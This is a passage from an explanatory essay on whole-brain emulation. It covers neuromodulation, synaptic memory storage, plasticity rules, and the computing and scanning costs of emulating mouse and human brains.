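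The map shows which neurons could signal to which others. A neuron may make a peptide without releasing it, or release too little to reach a cell that has the receptor, so the real network is probably sparser. Still, the map suggests that builders of an emulation who know which genes each cell type uses can infer most of the possible routes and then fit the strength of each route to recordings.

### One circuit, several rhythms

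The crab's stomach circuit shows most clearly why those routes matter. Adding different modulators to the dish changes how fast the circuit runs, which neurons take part and when each one fires, even though the cells and synapses stay the same. In 1990, Dickinson, Mecsas and Marder found that a single peptide could merge two separate rhythms in the lobster into one.

Swensen and Marder (2001) explained one such difference in *Modulators with Convergent Cellular Actions Elicit Distinct Circuit Outputs*. Six modulators switch on the same electrical current in the crab's neurons, but each acts on a different set of cells and produces a different rhythm. The peptide proctolin affects several types of neuron that another peptide, CCAP, does not. With CCAP present, the researchers used electrodes to inject an imitation of the current into two of these types, and the rhythm became statistically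 indistinguishable from the one proctolin produces.

A modeller could represent this by letting some property g_i of neuron i, such as the size of a current, depend on the modulators around it:

g_i = g_i⁰ · (1 + Σ_m r_im · c_m).

Here c_m is the concentration of modulator m, r_im is how sensitive neuron i is to it, and g_i⁰ is the property's value without modulators. The concentrations change from minute to minute, but many neurons share them. The sensitivities differ between cell types, which is why proctolin and CCAP have different effects, but they may be fairly stable within a type. An emulation of this kind of circuit needs a few shared variables that change with time and a table of sensitivities, some of which could come from gene-expression atlases.

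Without those variables, parameters fitted to a crab circuit under proctolin would give the wrong rhythm under CCAP. Similarly, an emulation fitted to a person's brain while alert might be unable to become drowsy, frightened or bored. Drugs that alter motivation work largely through the same neuromodulatory systems.

### Gap junctions, electric fields and myelin

Gap junctions are the channels that form electrical synapses, such as the one missing from the simulated fly's escape circuit. The current through a gap junction is G · (V_j − V_i), where V_i and V_j are the two cells' voltages and G is how easily current passes between them. Even a point neuron model can include a gap junction with little extra computation, if the modeller knows its location and strength.

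Finding electrical synapses is the harder part, because many electron microscope scans made for connectomics don't resolve them reliably. Labels for the proteins that form them would help. Haas, Zavala and Landisman showed in 2011 that activity can weaken electrical synapses for a long time in slices of rat thalamus, so an emulation should use a measured value of G for each pair and, in a long run, update it.

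The currents that flow when neurons signal also produce electric fields. Anastassiou and colleagues (2011), in *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, applied weak fields to rat neurons in slices. The fields changed a neuron's voltage by less than half a millivolt but could still shift the timing of its spikes, particularly when the fields varied slowly.

The test from the first section gives an unusually clear answer for electric fields. The currents in the neurons determine the field, so a model that tracks where those currents flow can calculate it without further measurement. A point neuron model can't do this directly, because the currents entering and leaving each cell would cancel at a single point, so it would also need the cell's shape or a fitted approximation. Since the field's effect on each neuron is so small, it seems reasonable to leave fields out of a first emulation and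 test them later.

Myelin is the fatty insulation that glial cells called oligodendrocytes wrap around axons, and it speeds up spikes. A spike travelling 10 centimetres at 5 metres a second takes 20 milliseconds. A 10% change in speed shifts its arrival by about 2 milliseconds, which is enough to matter where two signals have to arrive together. Myelin also changes with experience. McKenzie and colleagues reported in 2014 that adult mice unable to make new oligodendrocytes were worse at learning to run on a wheel with unevenly spaced rungs.

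An electron microscope shows myelin clearly, so a scan can provide a starting conduction delay for every long axon. An emulation can keep these delays fixed for an hour of running time, but over years it would need a rule for changing them, and nobody has worked out an adequate one.

### Shared variables or a state for every cell?

The evidence is consistent with modelling changes in arousal and effort using one slow variable for each modulator in each brain region, plus a few for the astrocytes' delayed response. These variables would add very little computation, since they change thousands of times more slowly than a neuron's voltage. Their starting values also wouldn't need to be scanned, because most would settle within minutes of the emulation starting.

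Some results are harder to capture with a single value per region. In *Gliotransmission of D-serine promotes thirst-directed behaviors in Drosophila*, the same dose of glutamate raised calcium in some astrocytes, lowered it in others and left the rest unchanged, within one fly. Astrocytes often responded to other transmitters the same way they responded to glutamate, which suggests that one extra number for each cell might capture much of the difference. If that number is fixed for each type of astrocyte, a model would only need to set it once per type.

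*Network-level encoding of local neurotransmitters in cortical astrocytes* gives evidence both for and against modelling neighbouring astrocytes as a single average. A brief input to a small part of one mouse astrocyte caused long-lasting calcium activity in the surrounding cells, so neighbours share part of their state. But the activity that spread differed between GABA and glutamate, and a single average would lose that difference. This activity may affect how the network responds to later inputs.

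The shared variables would probably be enough for an emulation meant to reproduce a few minutes of ordinary behaviour. An emulation that has to preserve recent memories may need a value for each astrocyte, and the studies by Williamson and Dewa are the main reason to think so. A map of the links inside each astrocyte would be necessary only if something like Kozachkov's theory were true.

The zebrafish is the obvious animal for testing this, because researchers can already record its neurons and astrocytes together while it behaves. They could train a model to forecast neural activity from past neural activity alone, then add one shared noradrenaline variable, and then add each astrocyte's calcium. If adding the astrocytes didn't improve forecasts for behaviour the model hadn't seen, there would be little reason to track every astrocyte, at least over the length of the recording. The comparison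 should include periods when the fish gives up swimming, because a model tested only on steady swimming could forecast well without any glia.

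## Which molecular details hold memories and govern learning?

An emulation that remembers a person's past needs the physical traces of that person's memories. To keep learning, it also needs the rules by which the brain makes new traces. The traces depend on a person's experiences, so a scan has to capture them in each brain being emulated. The rules are probably similar across people, so researchers could work them out in other brains. But the rules are harder to discover, because a scan shows a synapse at a single moment and doesn't show how it changes.

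### How precisely the brain sets a synapse

Most neuroscientists, including a majority in a recent survey, think long-term memory is stored mainly in which neurons connect and how strongly. A connectome shows the connections, but researchers have to infer their strengths from how the synapses look in a scan.

The best evidence that a synapse's strength can be estimated from its size comes from Holler and colleagues' 2021 experiment on mouse cortex. The response they measured in the receiving neuron grew in proportion to the size of the synapses. If that holds generally, a modeller can calculate strength by multiplying size by a constant. The sample was small and covered only one kind of connection, so other kinds may need different constants.

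Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, asked how finely the brain adjusts these sizes. Sometimes one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have had the same history of activity, so they should match if that history sets their strength precisely. The group measured spine heads, the swollen tips where most excitatory synapses sit, in tissue from the rat hippocampus. In 17 pairs of spines that shared both an axon and a dendrite, the two heads had nearly the same volume, with a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083. Spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites were no more alike than spines paired at random.

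The largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues divided this range into steps that an ideal observer could tell apart 69% of the time, and counted 26 of them. The information in one choice among 26 sizes is

log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits,

compared with one bit for a switch that is either on or off.

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the main block of tissue by sorting its 288 complete spine heads into bins as wide as the typical mismatch within a pair. They found 24 bins and calculated the entropy

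H = Σ_k p_k · log₂(1/p_k),

where p_k is the share of spines in bin k. If every bin were equally full, H would be log₂ 24, or 4.59 bits. The real, uneven distribution gave 4.1. The bin width came from only ten pairs, and the standard error on the 24 was 5.4, but this hardly affects the number of bits. Nineteen sizes would give 4.2 bits at most, and 29 would give 4.9.

The mismatch within pairs also indicates how accurate a scan for an emulation has to be. If the brain sets a synapse's strength only to within about 10%, measuring it much more precisely gains little. At 4.7 bits each, the strengths of a human brain's roughly 170 trillion synapses would fit in about 100 terabytes. This assumes that synapses throughout the human brain are as precise as those in one part of the rat hippocampus, which nobody has shown.

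Synapses also change size when an animal isn't learning anything. The review *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* reports that these spontaneous changes are significant enough to cast doubt on whether single synapses can store memories stably, and that newer theories place memory in the connections of a whole network. Bartol's matched pairs suggest that the drift is limited, at least in that part of the hippocampus, because independent drift would have made the two synapses in each pair differ more in size. If memories are spread over many synapses, scanning becomes easier, because the combined signal from N synapses grows in proportion to N, while independent measurement errors grow only as √N.

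### What an electron microscope misses

Electron microscope images show shapes but little chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues list what is mostly missing: the transmitter a neuron releases, the types of receptor at a synapse, the distribution of ion channels, and the proteins that distinguish cell types. The images also don't show phosphorylation, in which cells attach phosphate groups to proteins such as enzymes, receptors and channels to switch them on or off.

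A synapse's size can stand in for some of its molecular detail. Bartol and colleagues note that in hippocampal synapses, size correlates strongly with the number of AMPA receptors, the number of transmitter packets ready for release, and the probability of releasing one. A neuron's transmitter can usually be inferred from its cell type. Ion channels are a bigger problem, because learning can make a neuron more or less excitable for days, and the neuron's shape shows little sign of the change.

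Most phosphorylation is probably safe to lose. The signals that strong activity sets off inside a synapse typically fade within seconds or minutes, so an emulation without them would lose little more than the person's most recent thoughts. The possible exceptions are a few kinases (enzymes that attach phosphate groups) that may stay active for as long as a memory lasts.

### Memories that outlast their proteins

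The proteins in a synapse break down and are replaced within days, weeks or at most months, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Molecular Bond That Helps Secure Your Memories* (2025), yet some memories last a lifetime. In 1984 Francis Crick suggested that interacting proteins could keep a synapse strong if new molecules joined them before all the old ones had gone.

The leading candidate is a kinase called PKMζ. It strengthens synapses and, unlike its close relatives, stays active without a continuing signal. A neuron makes more of it after strong stimulation, but the kinase then has to act at the right synapses. Each neuron has around 10,000 synapses, and learning strengthens only a few percent of them, according to Scientific American's *Brain Scientists Finally Discover the Glue that Makes Memories Stick for a Lifetime*.

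A protein called KIBRA seems to hold the kinase PKMζ where it is needed. In *KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory*, Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) studied long-term potentiation (LTP), the lasting increase in a synapse's strength after intense stimulation. They strengthened one set of synapses in a slice of mouse hippocampus, waited three hours, and added ζ-stat, a drug that stops PKMζ from binding to KIBRA. The strengthened synapses returned to their earlier strength and stayed there after the researchers washed the drug out. An unstimulated set in the same slice didn't measurably change. The group also trained mice to avoid the part of a rotating arena where they received shocks. Mice that received the drug in the hippocampus a day later had lost the memory when tested two days after that.

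Sceptics have long pointed out that mice without the gene for PKMζ still remember and show LTP in the hippocampus. The researchers answer that a related kinase, PKCι/λ, takes over. The drug ζ-stat had no effect on mice without PKMζ, so its effects in normal mice are unlikely to be a general side effect. *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial* (2026), from the same laboratory, tested whether PKCι/λ compensates by deleting both kinases from the hippocampus. LTP then faded within one to two hours. The mice learned to avoid the shocks as well as other mice did during their first half-hour session, but did not remember from one day to the next.

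Individual KIBRA and PKMζ molecules last only a few days, but Hsieh, Cano and colleagues found in *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory* (2026) that ζ-stat disrupted a four-week-old memory in a comparison of groups of five mice. They think that pairs of the two proteins join into clusters of six or more molecules, and that when one molecule breaks down, the rest of the cluster can bind a replacement. The evidence for these clusters is indirect, because they predicted the structure with AlphaFold 3, a program that models the shapes of proteins.

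A scan may not need to map PKMζ at every synapse. If the kinase keeps a synapse strong, and the synapse's size reveals its strength, then measuring size is enough. An emulation also wouldn't need to simulate the kinase to preserve that strength, since a computer can store a number for decades. The molecules matter more for how synapses change after the scan. Suppose two synapses are the same size, but one has held its strength for a month and the other grew an hour ago and is about to shrink. Without labels for the proteins, a model would treat the two alike. This error should mostly affect memories from the last few hours before the scan, since older changes will have either lasted or faded.

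The amount of KIBRA matters too. The review *From Synapses to Circuits, the Role of KIBRA and the WWC Family* reports that both deleting the gene and producing too much of the protein impair spatial memory in mice. In people, variants of the gene are associated with differences in how well they remember. As with the COMT variant, a genetic test would help only if someone knew how to adjust the model's learning to match the person's variant.

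### Is memory inside the cell?

The psychologist Randy Gallistel argues that synaptic strengths are a poor way to store a quantity, such as a length of time, and that neurons must keep such quantities in molecules inside the cell. If he is right about memory in general, even a perfect map of synapses and their strengths would miss much of what a person knows.

The best evidence for this view comes from Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellar cortex. If a puff of air to the eye always follows a tone after the same delay, an animal learns to blink just before the puff. According to *Kir3 channel blockade in the cerebellar cortex suppresses performance of classically conditioned Purkinje cell responses*, Purkinje cells normally fire 50 to 100 times a second, which inhibits the neurons that drive the blink. After training, they pause at the right moment and release the blink.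 On the usual account, different inputs to the cell become active at different times after the tone, and learning weakens the ones that are active when the pause should come.

Johansson and colleagues removed that source of timing in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (2014). In ferrets, they replaced the tone with direct electrical stimulation of the fibres that feed the Purkinje cell, so the input had no temporal pattern for the cell to select from. The cell still learned a well-timed pause over hundreds of milliseconds. Inhibition from neighbouring cells doesn't seem to produce the pause either. *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* (2022), which Gallistel co-wrote, reports that the pause persisted when a drug blocked this inhibition but disappeared when researchers blocked mGlu7, a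 receptor at the synapses onto the Purkinje cell.

These experiments are good evidence that the cell itself measures the interval, but they reveal less about where it stores the result. The duration might depend on the number or state of certain proteins at each synapse. The memory would then be synaptic, but a scan that records only synapse size would miss it. An emulation built from such a scan might blink too early or too late, and perhaps mistime other skilled movements, until it relearned them. The ferret experiments are not evidence that cells store faces or events in this way.

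*A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* cites two further findings against the idea that changes in synaptic strength explain all of memory. In one, Ryan and colleagues trained mice to fear a place and then gave them a drug that blocks protein synthesis. The mice appeared to forget, and the neurons that had been active in training lost their extra synaptic strength. But when the researchers activated those neurons with light, the mice froze in fear. The neurons had kept their preferential connections with one another, so the memory may have survived in the wiring, which a connectome would record.

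The other finding is harder to explain with a connectome alone. Chen and colleagues grew neurons of the sea slug *Aplysia* in a dish and trained them with pulses of serotonin, which made them form new contacts. Treatments that disrupt memory returned the number of contacts to its original level, but the neurons lost old contacts as well as new ones, apparently at random. Signs of the memory still remained. In 2018, Bédécarrats and colleagues from the same laboratory reported that RNA could transfer a memory. They gave slugs electric shocks until they overreacted to touch, then injected RNA from the shocked slugs' nervous systems into untrained slugs, which began to overreact too.

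This kind of learning, called sensitisation, is a general increase in responsiveness. RNA could cause it by making sensory neurons more excitable, as a hormone might, without containing any record of what happened to the donor. The experiment didn't transfer a specific association, such as one between a tone and a shock. The result is a reason for an emulation to include each neuron's excitability, which molecular labels might reveal, but weak evidence that RNA stores the kinds of memory most people would want an emulation to keep.

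Memories can't depend on the exact atoms in a synapse, because the brain replaces those atoms while the memories stay. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that quantum states in microtubules, the protein tubes that support a cell from inside, contribute to thought. The usual objection is decoherence, the loss of quantum states through contact with their surroundings. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such states would last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a warm brain, about a ten-billionth of the duration of a spike. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed Tegmark's assumptions and estimated 10 to 100 microseconds, which is still shorter than a spike. Matthew Fisher has suggested that the nuclei of phosphorus atoms could hold quantum states for far longer, but nobody has shown that these states affect when neurons fire. Quantum mechanics does determine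 how ordinary proteins react, but a model can account for that by using measured reaction rates.

### Rules for different timescales

An emulation that learns has to apply several update rules at once, because different processes change synapses at different speeds.

| How long the change takes or lasts | What changes | What the model must track |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of milliseconds to seconds | Transmitter ready for release | One or two fast variables per synapse |
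| Minutes to an hour or two | Receptors at the synapse, active kinases | Recent activity on both sides of the synapse |
| Hours to days | New proteins and gene expression | Which changes will last, and the cell's supply of proteins |
| Days to months | New and lost synapses | The wiring itself |

Modellers have good rules for the fastest changes. In a standard one, the strength of a synapse's response to a spike is

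A · u · x,

where A is its maximum strength, x is the share of transmitter ready for release, and u is the share of that which the spike releases. Each spike lowers x, which then recovers over a fraction of a second or so. In many synapses u also rises for a while after a spike. Depending on which effect is stronger, repeated spikes weaken or strengthen the response.

For longer-lasting changes, the best-known rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Let Δt be the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's spike. The synapse then changes by

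Δw = A₊ · e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0, and
Δw = −A₋ · e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0.

Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens when its input arrives just before the neuron fires and weakens when the input arrives just after. The constants A₊ and A₋ set the size of the change, and τ₊ and τ₋, both roughly 20 milliseconds, set how quickly it shrinks as the gap between the spikes grows. Bi and Poo measured this rule in 1998 in rat hippocampal neurons grown in a dish, pairing the spikes dozens of times.

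The rule is easy to compute, but it may not describe a living brain. Experiments on slices and cultures usually bathe the neurons in more calcium than brain fluid contains. When Inglebert and colleagues used realistic calcium levels in slices of hippocampus in 2020, pairs of single spikes left the synapses unchanged or weakened them. The synapses strengthened only when the neurons fired in bursts or at a higher rate.

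A bigger problem came from recordings in running mice. Place cells are hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. In 2017, Bittner and colleagues found that a cell can begin firing at a particular spot after a single plateau potential, a long-lasting rise in dendritic voltage that resembles the calcium spikes described earlier. When they triggered a plateau by injecting current, the cell began to fire near that place on later laps. Inputs that had been active seconds before or after the plateau had grown stronger. For an input that arrives one second before a spike, the spike-timing formula gives e^(−50) of the maximum change, or about 2 × 10⁻²², which is effectively zero.

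This is behavioural time scale plasticity. In 2021 Milstein and colleagues modelled it with a rule of roughly this form:

dw/dt = k₊ · (w_max − w) · q₊(e·P) − k₋ · w · q₋(e·P)

Here e is a trace that an active synapse leaves, P is a signal from the plateau, and both fade slowly enough to overlap across seconds. The functions q₊ and q₋ set how the overlap drives strengthening and weakening, and k₊ and k₋ set how fast each happens. Because each term also depends on the current strength w, the same event can strengthen a weak synapse and weaken a strong one.

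An emulation that uses only the spike-timing rule would miss this way of learning, which may be how the hippocampus records one-time events. To include it, a model must produce plateaus at the right moments, which a point neuron can't do without an added compartment or a substitute. Researchers know much less about whether other brain regions follow the same rule.

Whether a change in a synapse lasts depends partly on activity at other synapses. Frey and Morris showed in 1997 that a weak stimulus that normally strengthens a synapse for only a few hours has a lasting effect if other synapses on the same cell are strongly stimulated at around the same time. The usual explanation is that the weak stimulus leaves a temporary tag on the synapse, which then captures proteins the cell makes in response to the strong stimulus. A learning rule based only on the two neurons a synapse connects can't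 reproduce this effect.

Bartol's matched pairs put a further limit on any proposed rule. A synapse often fails to release transmitter when a spike arrives. If it releases with probability p, the number of releases over n spikes has a coefficient of variation of

√[(1 − p) / (n·p)].

If each spike has a 0.1 probability of triggering release, it takes about 1,300 spikes to reduce the relative variation in the number of releases to 0.083, the variation in size between the paired synapses. At one spike a second, that takes 22 minutes. The paired synapses would not stay so alike if each release sharply changed their size, so Bartol and colleagues infer that synapses average their activity over minutes. It isn't obvious how this fits with learning from a single plateau potential. Perhaps a quick change comes first and slower processes then adjust the size.

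### Running with frozen synapses

Most brain models, including the fly models that walk and feed, avoid these difficulties by leaving out lasting plasticity. They do so partly because the data are limited. A connectome gives connection strengths at only one moment, and even the best recordings for testing a model last only minutes or hours.

Freezing the synapses is also safer than using a bad learning rule. Under the spike-timing rule, inputs that make a neuron fire grow stronger, which makes the neuron fire more and strengthens them again. Real neurons have slower processes that limit this feedback. If a model got the balance slightly wrong, its activity could become seizure-like or stop, or, less dramatically, its temperament could change.

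A frozen human emulation could probably stay on a subject only while actively holding it in mind, which fits the earlier estimate of seconds to minutes. Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain in 1953, could hold a conversation but forgot it soon after his attention moved elsewhere. A frozen emulation would be worse off than Molaison, because he could still learn new hand movements over several days, so many of his synapses must have kept changing.

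In the mice without PKMζ and PKCι/λ, synapses could still strengthen for an hour or two, and the animals could learn within a session. An emulation with the faster learning rules but no lasting storage might similarly work for an afternoon and not remember it the next day. An operator could also restart a fully frozen emulation from the same saved state every few minutes. It would behave plausibly each time, but it could never build on what it had done in earlier runs.

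### Measuring a synapse that can be imaged only once

To work out an update rule, researchers need many examples of how a synapse of a known type and state had changed some hours after it received known inputs in a known chemical setting. Nobody can collect complete examples from an intact brain. Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy both require dead, sliced tissue. Expansion microscopy swells preserved tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve its synapses and labelled proteins. Other microscopes can follow spines in a living mouse for weeks, but only near the surface of the brain, and they show a spine's rough size but little of its chemistry.

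One remedy is to infer the rules from recordings of neural activity as an animal learns. Many different rules can produce the same change in average activity, so coarse recordings such as brain scans are unlikely to be enough. Recordings of single cells may work better. In 2020 Nayebi and colleagues trained artificial networks with four different learning rules and showed that a classifier could usually identify each network's rule from its activity. But the classifier was trained on examples of every candidate rule, and the rule a brain uses may not be among the candidates.

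Another approach is to grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in a controlled way, and preserve them at chosen times to measure their molecules. Each neuron can be measured only once, so mapping a process over time takes many neurons. Each measurement might cost $30 to $100, so a million would cost up to $100 million, and nobody knows whether a million would be enough. The neurons also need one to three months to mature. A more serious difficulty is that neurons in a dish may not behave as they would in a brain. For example, the spike-timing rule came from cultured neurons, and a change in calcium concentration was enough to undo it.

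The third option is to simulate the molecules in a synapse and derive the rule from their chemistry. A simulation shows every molecule at every moment, and in principle researchers could adapt it to someone's genes by changing the proteins. But it needs reaction rates for a great many proteins, and most of those rates haven't been measured in living synapses. It is also extremely slow. In 2025 Bartol's group simulated one signalling pathway in a single spine, and ten seconds of activity took about ten days on one computer node. At that speed, an hour would take about ten years, and lasting plasticity involves many more pathways over many hours.

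The most informative experiments so far have intervened in living animals. Bittner and colleagues found the plateau rule by recording from single cells in running mice and triggering the plateaus themselves, which showed what caused the synapses to change. This work proceeds slowly, one neuron at a time, but it can show which rules are worth measuring in a dish or simulating in detail. A demanding test of the result would be to track synapses under a microscope in a living mouse, predict from the activity around each one how it will change over the following week, and check whether the predictions are more accurate than assuming random drift.

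## What does each level of detail cost to scan and to run?

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that a computer running a human brain in real time would need about 10¹⁵ operations per second to model the average activity of groups of neurons, and about 10³⁰ to track where the proteins sit inside every cell. The gap comes almost entirely from the choice of detail. The more detailed model tracks 10⁸ times as many quantities, updates them 10⁴ times as often and does 10³ times as much arithmetic at each update. Errors in counting the brain's parts matter far less. For example, the 2008 figures assumed up to 10¹⁵ synapses and recent ones assume about 1.7 × 10¹⁴, which changes the answer only sixfold.

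The American supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which is more than fast enough to run the first model but far too slow for the second.

### Working through one estimate

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a middle case. Each neuron has five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley ion channels, and each synapse follows the short-term rule A · u · x from the previous section. The model moves forward in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per second. If each step takes about 345 operations per neuron and 8 per synapse, a human brain needs

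neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 345 × 10⁴ ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷
synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴ ≈ 1.36 × 10¹⁹
total ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

The synapses account for 98% of the total, and most of that work achieves nothing. If neurons fire once a second on average, a typical synapse receives a spike in one step out of 10,000. In between, its variables drift back towards rest at a known rate. The share of available transmitter, for example, recovers as

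x(t + Δ) = 1 − (1 − x(t)) · e^(−Δ/τ),

where τ is the recovery time. A program can therefore ignore the synapse until the next spike arrives and then calculate its state in one go. This "event-driven" update takes about 100 operations per spike, so all the synapses together need

1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 1 × 100 = 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second,

which is 800 times less than before. The whole model gets only about 44 times cheaper, at 3.2 × 10¹⁷, because the neurons still need updating at every step. The savings also shrink when neurons fire faster, and keeping track of so many separate events takes work that this count leaves out.

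A mistake about how much dendritic detail is needed changes the computing estimate much more when updating is event-driven. With 500 compartments per neuron instead of five, the step-by-step program would need about three times as many operations, but the event-driven one would need over 90 times as many. The much simpler leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes only 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. A brain made of these, with event-driven synapses, would need at most about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

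### Memory and traffic between chips

Large brain models now mostly run on GPUs, the chips that AI companies use to train their models. Nvidia's H100 can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second on this kind of work, so in principle around 5,000 of them could handle the arithmetic of the event-driven model. But the chips also have to hold the brain's current state. At 16 bytes per synapse, enough for three changing values and the address of the receiving neuron, the synapses take up

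1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 16 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 2.7 petabytes.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so this takes 34,000 chips, most of whose arithmetic capacity would sit idle.

The chips must also read the memory fast enough. A step-by-step program reads every synapse 10,000 times a second, which would take 9 million H100s at about 3 terabytes per second each. Event-driven updating cuts the traffic to roughly 11 petabytes per second, which 3,600 chips could handle at full speed. But spikes go to synapses scattered all over memory, and scattered reads may reach only 10 to 30% of full speed. That raises the requirement to between 12,000 and 36,000 chips, about as many as are needed to hold the data. If neurons fire three times a second, the requirement triples.

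The chips also have to send one another spikes, and every chip must finish a step before any can start the next. With 20,000 chips, each would handle about 4.3 million neurons and need 11 to 22 microseconds of arithmetic per step, depending on numerical precision. Running in real time allows 100 microseconds per step. At ten times human speed, a step would last 10 microseconds, so the arithmetic alone would take too long. Hardware trends don't help much. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold.

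A rough 2026 estimate, with appendices mostly written by an AI model, is that a real-time emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. Renting 20,000, the central figure, at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. The estimate includes extra memory for lasting plasticity, but the central figure depends on deleting many of the weakest synapses. Nobody has tried this in a detailed brain model, and it might also erase some of the person's memories. Without deleting synapses, the emulation would need about 40,000 chips and cost $80,000 an hour.

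*Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, estimates that a human brain made of point neurons, the simplest possible kind, would need about 20,000 GPUs and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. That is in the same range as the five-compartment model, because most of the memory holds synapses, and simplifying the neurons doesn't reduce the number of synapses. A mouse brain made of point neurons would need about 20 GPUs.

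### The largest runs so far

In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) ran a model with 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, as many as a human brain has, and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. Simulating one second of brain time took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times. Schons reports that the group simulated about five minutes of brain time and attributes the slowness mainly to GPUs waiting for messages from one another.

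The wiring came from MRI scans of one of the researchers. These divided the brain into about 24,000 small blocks and gave rough probabilities of a connection between each pair, so the model doesn't reproduce any person's actual synapses. It also has only about 560 synapses per neuron, compared with roughly 2,000 in the estimate above. Lu and colleagues say they left out signal delays, many receptors and ion channels, and learning, among other things. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a technical paper on the same platform, says the model advanced in steps of one millisecond. After one second, this produced voltage errors of about 5% relative to a run with much finer steps, and the errors grew in longer runs.

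The group adjusted the model until its simulated blood-oxygen signals matched those in the brain scans, with an average correlation of 0.93 at rest. This match is weak evidence that the simulated neurons behaved like real ones. A version with only 200 million neurons produced nearly the same signals, so the match can't show that the other 85.8 billion behaved realistically.

A simulation of the mouse cortex used far fewer neurons but modeled each in much more detail, with hundreds of compartments per neuron. In November 2025, University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) announced the model, which has more than 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. A Japanese and American team ran it on all 158,976 nodes of the supercomputer Fugaku. It ran up to 32 times slower than a real cortex, according to GeekWire, and Anton Arkhipov, a senior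 member of the team, called that impressive for such a detailed model. Arkhipov also said that it lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input, and that running a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate."

The dendrites were simpler than the number of compartments suggests. The *Publication* page for Neulite, the simulation software, says that the run used "perisomatic" neurons, which have voltage-sensitive ion channels at the cell body and passive dendrites. The simulation therefore computed hundreds of compartments per neuron but left out the local dendritic spikes that are the main reason to use so many compartments. According to Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations*, the software supports one kind of synapse and, by default, only a constant input current.

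The Fugaku run also shows that counting operations can be a poor guide to the machine time a simulation needs. At its peak speed, the machine could have done 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations in the 32 seconds it took to simulate one second of a mouse's cortex. The step-by-step estimate happens to give the same number for one second of an entire human brain. Each node had only about 57 neurons to simulate, so much of the capacity probably went unused. Arkhipov thinks a macaque brain with 6 billion neurons could fit on the same machine.

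### Scanning with electrons or with light

Neither of these models used a synapse-level map of the brain it represented, because no such map exists for any whole mammalian brain. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, so a scan needs voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of roughly 10 to 20 nanometres to follow them.

For electron microscopy, technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals and cut it into sections about 30 nanometres thick, or repeatedly shave the surface of a block and image what is left. The fastest machines scan with 91 beams at once and, allowing for downtime, record 100 to 200 million voxels per second. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels of 10 nanometres, so the scan takes

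5 × 10¹⁷ / (2 × 10⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 80 machine-years,

or twenty machines running for four years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger.

For expansion microscopy, technicians loosen the proteins in the gel-soaked tissue so that they can move apart, then add water to make the tissue swell evenly. They often repeat the process with a second gel. The LICONN method expands tissue about 16-fold in each direction, so a human brain would fill about 5 cubic metres. LICONN distinguishes details about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth, and traced neurons about as accurately as the best electron microscopy. But it is slow, and took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. The ExA-SPIM microscope records voxels 56 times as fast, but so far its resolution has been much too coarse to show synapses.

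| Method | Mouse brain (machine-years) | Human brain (machine-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 91-beam electron microscope | 80 | 190,000 |
| LICONN as demonstrated | 370 | 890,000 |
| LICONN at ExA-SPIM speed (not yet built) | 7 | 16,000 |

An advanced electron microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and about as much again to maintain over three to five years, so a human scan would cost something like $100 billion. An ExA-SPIM microscope costs $175,000 to $250,000. If one at that price could produce LICONN-quality images, 16,000 of them could scan a human brain in a year for about $3 billion to $4 billion, plus staff, chemicals and storage. Schons, more cautiously, multiplies the expected price of the first mouse connectome by a thousand to get about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each later one. Much of the difference depends on whether anyone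 builds the faster microscope and gets the chemistry to work evenly across a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has tried expansion near this scale.

The images would also take up far more space than the emulation. At two bytes per voxel, images of a mouse brain take up about an exabyte (10¹⁸ bytes) and those of a human brain 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, roughly a million times the memory needed to run the emulation. Compression has shrunk electron microscope images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce the images of a human brain to around 20 exabytes.

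### What each molecular marker adds

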